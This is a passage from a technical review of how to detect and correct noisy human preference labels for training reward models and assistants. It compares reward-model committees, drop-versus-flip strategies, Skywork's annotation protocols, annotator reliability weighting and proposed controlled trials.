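Yeh and colleagues checked their committee of reward models by having three people relabel 160 of the pairs. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. They agreed with the original label more often when more reward models supported it. In one pair, where no model supported the original label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator had preferred a response that advised talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

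The team then looked at pairs in the group with no committee support where the new majority also opposed the original label. They classed 64% of these as clear labelling mistakes. The group makes up 7.1% of the dataset, so its clear mistakes are less than 5% of all labels. Other groups also contain mistakes, but many of their disputes had different causes, such as subjective questions or annotators with different standards for a good answer. In the harmlessness data, both responses were often bad, and more careful annotators would not fix a pair in which, for example, both responses explain how to cheat in an exam.

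### When to drop a label and when to flip it

Once a program has flagged a label, the developer can delete the pair or reverse the label. Reversing keeps the pair, but it makes every correct flagged label wrong, so it lowers the noise rate only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Deleting lowers the noise rate if flagged labels are wrong more often than the rest.

Methods for detecting wrong labels are often too inaccurate to justify reversing the labels they flag. In a test for *PLC-DPO*, researchers flipped 20% of UltraFeedback's labels at random and used their method to estimate how likely each label was to have been flipped. The method gave a flipped pair a higher estimate than an untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

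Suppose, for example, that the estimates for flipped and untouched labels follow two bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that 200 out of 1,000 labels are wrong and the developer flags the 200 most suspicious. About 85 of the flagged labels would be wrong, and the other 115 would be right.

| Treatment | Labels left | Wrong labels | Noise rate | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
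| Leave everything | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 360 |
| Drop the flagged labels | 800 | 115 | 14% | 406 |
| Flip the flagged labels | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 292 |

The last column multiplies the number of labels by (1 − 2 × noise rate)², the value of a label with random errors. Dropping gains about 13% in information, and flipping loses 19%. (*PLC-DPO* itself adjusts labels by degrees during training, which limits the harm from a wrong guess.)

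Dropping pairs can also fail if the filter uses the wrong criterion. Gao and colleagues discarded close pairs, whatever their labels. This didn't help against uniform flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. With a confidence threshold of 80%, it consistently helped against the two kinds of noise that affect close pairs most, even though it removed more than half of the data. A 99% threshold left too little data, and performance suffered. The filter used the true scores, which developers don't have.

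Flipping a label makes more sense when a committee of reward models unanimously disagrees with it. Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that no reward model supported, deleted the harmlessness pairs with little support, and kept the other disputed pairs, which they treated as differences in taste. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting data with DPO. GPT-4o compared its responses to 100 prompts with those of a model trained on the original data, and rated them as good or better 77% of the time.

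They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But they tested each model on the test set from its own version of the data, so this figure is much weaker evidence than the comparison of responses.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The broadest comparison, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), applied 13 cleaning methods to Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference version of HelpSteer2.

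| What makes a pair suspect | Treatment | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Drop or flip | 2 |
| Eight models trained on the same dataset find the smallest margin in favour of the chosen response | Drop or flip | 2 |
| All six outside reward models prefer the rejected response | Drop or flip | 2 |
| At least four of the six prefer it | Drop or flip | 2 |
| The prompt is too simple | Drop | 1 |
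| The prompt repeats topics already covered | Drop | 1 |
| The prompt makes the chosen response too easy to predict, or doesn't help to predict it | Drop | 1 |
| The chosen and rejected responses compare badly on that same measure | Drop or flip | 2 |

For the main comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, and a reward model from outside the committee scored the responses. The benchmark therefore tests assistants directly, without training a separate reward model on the cleaned labels.

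Dropping the pairs that at least four reward models disputed was the only method that raised the average score on all four datasets:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority disputes: drop | Majority disputes: flip | All six dispute: drop | All six dispute: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
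| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

Five of the methods for finding suspect pairs were tested with both dropping the pairs and flipping their labels, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the datasets. Dropping had the higher average score in 16 of them. On Anthropic's data, flipping did better when the committee was unanimous, consistent with the earlier result from Yeh and colleagues.

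However, cleaning raised the average score above that of the uncleaned data in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. GPT-4o's judgments look more favourable, but they count ties in favour of the cleaned data, so two equally good models would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest margins gave a win-or-tie rate of 68% but lowered the average score from 4.11 to 3.89.

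On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs that all six models disputed cut the score by almost half, but dropping every pair that at least four disputed, which includes those same pairs, gave the best score in the table. Label quality alone can hardly explain both results. Chance differences between training runs, or a change in the mix of prompts, may matter as much.

The choice of judges may also make the committee's method look better than it is. Public reward models often learn from the same datasets, so the scoring model may share the committee's preferences even though it wasn't a member. Shared preferences can't fully explain the results, however, because GPT-4o was both a cleaner and a judge. When it dropped pairs from Anthropic's data and HelpSteer2, it rated assistants trained on the remaining pairs as good as or better than those trained on the uncleaned data less than half the time.

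Developers who see an assistant improve after they drop pairs can't assume that the deleted labels were wrong, because some of the benefit comes from removing poor prompts. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had disputed, they found many such prompts, including a bare greeting and a request for product descriptions with no data about the product. Flipping the label can't improve these pairs. The filter that kept only the most complex prompts ignored the labels, yet it raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72 while keeping about 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of Anthropic's training data.

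### Where cleaning helps most

Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other training algorithms, using the best method, which drops pairs that a majority of the committee disputed. Counting DPO, the method raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. They also used DPO to train four more language models. The method raised the score for all four models on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only two on UltraFeedback and only one on HelpSteer2, by a negligible 0.004 points.

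The weak result on HelpSteer2 may have occurred because NVIDIA had already dropped the pairs its annotators disagreed on, which left less for a program to remove than in Anthropic's lightly checked data. Another possible explanation is that HelpSteer2 has only 8,677 training pairs, about a nineteenth of Anthropic's total, so each deletion removes a larger share of the data. Researchers could easily separate the two explanations by cutting Anthropic's data to the same size and cleaning it again.

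The share of data to remove is also hard to set in advance. On Anthropic's data, removing the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the smallest margins gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, compared with 6.00 for no cleaning. Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best, but the scores fluctuate too much to support a precise figure. Their main results use whichever share performed best for the methods that need this setting, which slightly favours those methods.

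Committees of reward models can guide human checks as well as replace them. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck any label that all the reward models reject, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models are split. On Anthropic's data, the recheck would cover about 7% of pairs, or about 11,000 pairs in the training set. It would miss wrong labels that the models accept, so a vendor would still need to audit a random sample of accepted labels. The team tested only automatic cleaning, so their results don't show whether human rechecks would lead to a better model than flipping the rejected labels automatically.

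## Experiments that change the labelling procedure and retrain the reward model

To find out which labelling procedure produces the best reward model, a team has to collect human labels under each procedure and train a reward model on each set. Very few teams have published such a test. The clearest is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose main purpose was to build a large dataset from public preference pairs.

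### The same annotators under three procedures

Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, checked public pairs over about nine months. For the test, the same annotators checked three separate sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks:

- **Bare checking:** annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses.
- **Guidance for each pair:** they also saw notes written by a language model on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good response, and how to judge this particular pair.
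- **Full protocol:** they also had a search engine and AI tools. They had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

The team started from a reward model trained on an earlier filtered dataset, and added the pairs from each procedure:

| Training data | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
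| With bare checking | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With guidance for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Using separate sets prevented annotators from remembering their earlier decisions, but one set might have contained better pairs than another. The team therefore first trained a reward model on each set, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from checking alone could easily be chance, and the further 0.7 points from guidance are hardly more convincing. The 2.1-point difference between guidance and the full protocol is much harder to attribute to chance.

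The paper gives only one score for each procedure, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Practice may also have raised the full protocol's score if the annotators used it last. Still, the weak result for bare checking matters to anyone who pays for a second reader, because a person who rereads a pair with no new information may well miss the same false claim as the first annotator.

Another comparison suggests that the AI tools helped almost only with objective pairs. The team relabelled pairs that people had already verified, using other methods. People without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while a combination of people and AI models matched it on 87% and 77%. The comparison favours the combination, because AI tools had also helped to produce the verified labels. About three quarters of Skywork's data was objective, so a project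 that mostly compares tone or style would probably gain less.

### Human checking against automatic checking

The Skywork team also compared human checking with automatic checking, in which several AI models voted. Automatic checking raised the score by 0.1 points, which the researchers say could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. Showing the AI models similar pairs that people had verified added another 0.9.

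The gains of 2.3 and 0.9 points add up to the full protocol's gain of 3.2 points. The researchers kept the rest of their method unchanged in the three-way test, so the result of 74.2 probably includes some benefit from AI labels based on human examples. If so, a better human procedure improved the labels on many pairs that no person had read. A project that trains only on its annotators' own labels might gain less.

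The difference grew over eight rounds of checking and retraining:

| Treatment of the pairs | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Automatic checking, rejected pairs dropped | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Automatic checking, rejected pairs also used with flipped labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided checking, rejected pairs dropped | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided checking, rejected pairs also used with flipped labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

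Quantity did not make up for the lack of checking. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the starting model.

Flipping the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. This fits the rule that flipping lowers the noise rate only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In a later check, people agreed with 92% of the flips proposed by two reward models from the human-guided process, but with only 57% to 61% of those proposed by older Skywork reward models.

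These experiments varied the information and tools annotators had, and whether people took part. They did not vary the use of gold items, hidden duplicates or dismissals. The results therefore support helping annotators check facts, but they don't show whether testing annotators improves the reward model.

### Giving some annotators less weight

The nearest public tests of removing weak annotators use MultiPref, which records who gave each label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability r for each annotator while training an assistant. As in Crowd-BT, r is the chance that the annotator's label is correct. They combine it with p, the probability that the model in training currently gives to the annotator's choice:

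weight = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Suppose the model gives the annotator's choice a 30% chance of being better. If the annotator has a reliability of 0.9, the label gets a weight of 0.79. At a reliability of 0.6, the weight is 0.39, and the remaining 0.61 goes to the opposite label, so training moves the model away from what the annotator chose.

The main experiments used four training algorithms and two language models, and tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares an assistant's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The method raised win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points. The paper also reports clear gains on MultiPref. But the weights depend partly on whether the model already agrees with a label, so some of the gain could come from ignoring unusual labels rather than careless annotators.

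In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) separate some of these effects. They applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref's 227 annotators, with three possible answers: first response, second response or tie. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. Arena-Hard, the second test in the table, uses difficult user requests.

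| Labels used | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Combined with equal weight for every annotator | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Re-estimated from annotators' reliability | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Re-estimated, with more weight on agreed pairs | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Re-estimating the labels raised both scores, but it also changed which pairs remained in the training data. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, and the researchers dropped all ties. This left 7,424 training pairs instead of 9,177. On Arena-Hard, removing low-confidence pairs did almost as well as re-estimating the labels. A fairer comparison would keep equal weights and drop the same number of contested pairs.

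The results on HelpSteer2 also suggest that selecting pairs matters more than identifying weak annotators. That dataset does not name its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first ratings as one person's, all the second ratings as another's, and so on. The adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score still rose, from 28.8% to 31.8%. They found systematic differences between the first, second and later ratings, and argue that these differences carry useful information. But NVIDIA asked for a fourth and fifth rating only when the first three differed widely, so a rating's position may indicate a difficult pair rather than an unreliable person.

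Even with real names, low reliability scores can mislead. MultiPref's annotators averaged 0.65, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. A vendor that dismissed the lowest scorers would have removed many people based on very little data.

Neither team dismissed any annotators or trained a separate reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding, before training, annotators whose consistency falls below a threshold, but they do not test this on a reward model. The best public evidence on removing annotators is still OpenAI's brief remark that leaving out those with poor agreement rates did not help.

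### Experts, crowd workers and repeated labels

MultiPref could also show whether expert labels produce a better reward model. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair in MultiPref has two labels from experts, who have a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two from ordinary crowd workers. A team could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd workers' labels, using the same pairs and the same number of labels for each. There seems to be no published result from such a test.

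Running the comparison at equal cost would also be useful. Suppose an expert label costs three times as much as a crowd label, and crowd workers are right 75% of the time. If errors are random and new pairs are free, experts would need to be right about 93% of the time to give the same value for money. They could be worth the price at a lower accuracy if they catch false claims that most crowd workers miss, since collecting more crowd labels would not correct those errors.

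*Clean or Annotate* (2021), a paper on classification, has a suitable design for comparing single and repeated labels. With a budget of 12,000 annotations, one model learns from 12,000 examples labelled once and another from 4,000 labelled three times. No public test of this kind appears to have used human preference labels and a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to this kind of experiment, but they changed how the labels entered training and didn't hold the cost equal. They trained some reward models on the majority label for each pair and others on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the average probability of the response the model favoured was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all the labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 66% and 58%. Training on all the labels made the model less confident on both kinds of pair, but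 it still didn't clearly separate pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

The researchers made more progress with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, to represent differences between people. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who buys several labels per pair to capture differences in taste may therefore need a different kind of reward model to use those labels.

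### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

A developer can save money by letting an AI model label most pairs and asking people about the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a method with four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these labels, and the software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice.
3. The software flips the labels that the reward model opposes most strongly. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
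4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted four times, and from the AI labels that the previous model supported. The cycle then repeats.

The researchers used 6% to 7% as many human labels as full human labelling would need. For comparison, they added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. They then trained assistants with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers with those of the same model before preference training:

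| Labels used to train the assistant | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, OpenAI's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Corrected human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels on every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Choosing doubtful pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random on both datasets. Each dataset had about 4,000 test prompts, so the difference on Anthropic's data is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, though variation between training runs may have contributed.

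Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers for this experiment from public Anthropic and OpenAI datasets rather than having people label pairs. They first trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction, which was 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. They used the resulting labels both as the human answers and as the answer key for measuring accuracy.

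On Anthropic's data, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels, but a reward model had already removed the labels that are hardest for reward models to predict, which made the task easier for the method. The win rates are better evidence because a separate AI judge decided them. But every simulated annotator gave the corrected answer to every doubtful pair. Real annotators make more mistakes on such pairs, and each mistake would count four times.

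The benefit of the human labels also depended on the rest of the method. In a test on Anthropic's data with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy after five rounds was 75.7% without human labels and 75.8% with them. It was 87.7% when the method also gave the human labels extra weight and filtered the AI labels. A developer who only sent hard pairs to people might therefore see almost no improvement.

### Controls without a public test

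No public experiment appears to have compared reward models trained on labels collected with and without gold items, attention checks, hidden duplicates, spot audits, calibration sessions or adjudication. Researchers have tested several of these controls on annotators but did not go on to train a reward model.

Public datasets rarely contain the information needed to run the missing tests afterwards. Huang and colleagues found very few that provide several labels for each pair, and of the two they used, only MultiPref identifies the annotators. The tests also require records of who failed which gold item and which labels a reviewer changed. Vendors could use their own records to train reward models with and without the labels of annotators who failed a test. They should also train a model with the same number of labels removed from randomly chosen annotators, to separate the effect of the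 test from the effect of less data.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

The Skywork test measured only reward models, but the team also trained assistants with four of its older and newer reward models. The results give some idea of how much a reward model's benchmark gain improves the assistant trained with it. The assistant scores in the table are averages over four tests of responses to user requests.

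| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant based on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The older 8-billion-parameter reward model and the newer 4-billion-parameter one have almost the same RewardBench score, but the Llama assistants trained with them differ by 6.6 points. Training with the older model lowered the assistant's score below its starting value of 33.2. NVIDIA measured its 1.4-point gain from filtering only on RewardBench, so the gain is weak evidence that filtering produces a better assistant.

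The four reward models ranked in the same order by average score on seven benchmarks as the assistants trained with them. That makes the 3.2-point gain from Skywork's full checking protocol more encouraging, though four models from one company are a small sample. Skywork also took the assistants' training prompts from its own preference data, which may have favoured the newer models. Many of the benchmarks also reward correct facts, mathematics and code, which the full protocol helps annotators check.

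Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have learned their peculiarities. A test set labelled by the project's own annotators has this problem. *TIGER* (2026) shows that such learning can be specific to individual raters. It trained a separate reward model on each of five raters' scores for research ideas; two of the raters were PhD researchers. For each rater, the model trained on their own scores predicted their preferences best.

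In simulations for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), test accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when the test set's fixed number of comparisons covered more responses per prompt, but the benefit soon shrank. There was no significant benefit when the reward model was used to train an assistant with proximal policy optimization.

### A fair trial

A trial of gold items could use eight teams of annotators, all working from the same list of pairs. The developer would randomly assign four teams to work with gold items and four without. Assigning whole teams is safer than assigning individuals, because colleagues talk to each other and a calibration session changes the whole group's habits.

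Every team should have the same budget, including the cost of its controls. If one item in twenty is a gold item, a team that can afford 10,000 answers will label only 9,500 pairs from the list. The developer would train a separate reward model on everything each team produced, to see whether the control is worth its cost. Training again on only the 9,500 pairs that all the teams had labelled would show whether the control improves the labels themselves.

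The same eight teams could test three controls at once: gold items, hidden duplicates and a calibration session. Each control can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, one for each team. Four teams would then work with each control and four without it. This works best if the controls don't strongly affect one another.

The developer should fix the training settings in advance and repeat each training run, since choosing the best saved version afterwards can create a gain of a few tenths of a point. But repeated runs don't show how much teams differ. If reward models from similar teams typically vary by 1 point, a trial with four teams on each side can reliably detect a difference of a little over 2 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 16 teams on each side.

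The test pairs should come from people who are on none of the teams and have not seen the project's annotation guidelines, and the pairs should not go through any of the controls being tested. The developer can use known errors for factual pairs and intended users' choices for matters of taste, as in a retest after a calibration session. The test set must also be large. If two reward models rank 10% of pairs differently, reliably detecting a 1-point difference in accuracy takes about 8,000 test pairs, while RewardBench has 2,985.

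Finally, the developer would train an assistant with each reward model and ask outside users to compare the assistants. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) found that assigning one worker to each item required the least labelling to decide which of two models was better. The developer should also record how much the annotators in each team agree before any filtering, to see whether the teams that agree most produce the best assistants.

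Skywork estimates that its annotations cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. At the upper price, collecting 10,000 answers from each of eight teams would cost $56,000, excluding the test set and computing. That is about a ninth of the smaller labelling contract in Lambert's example, although expert annotators would cost more.
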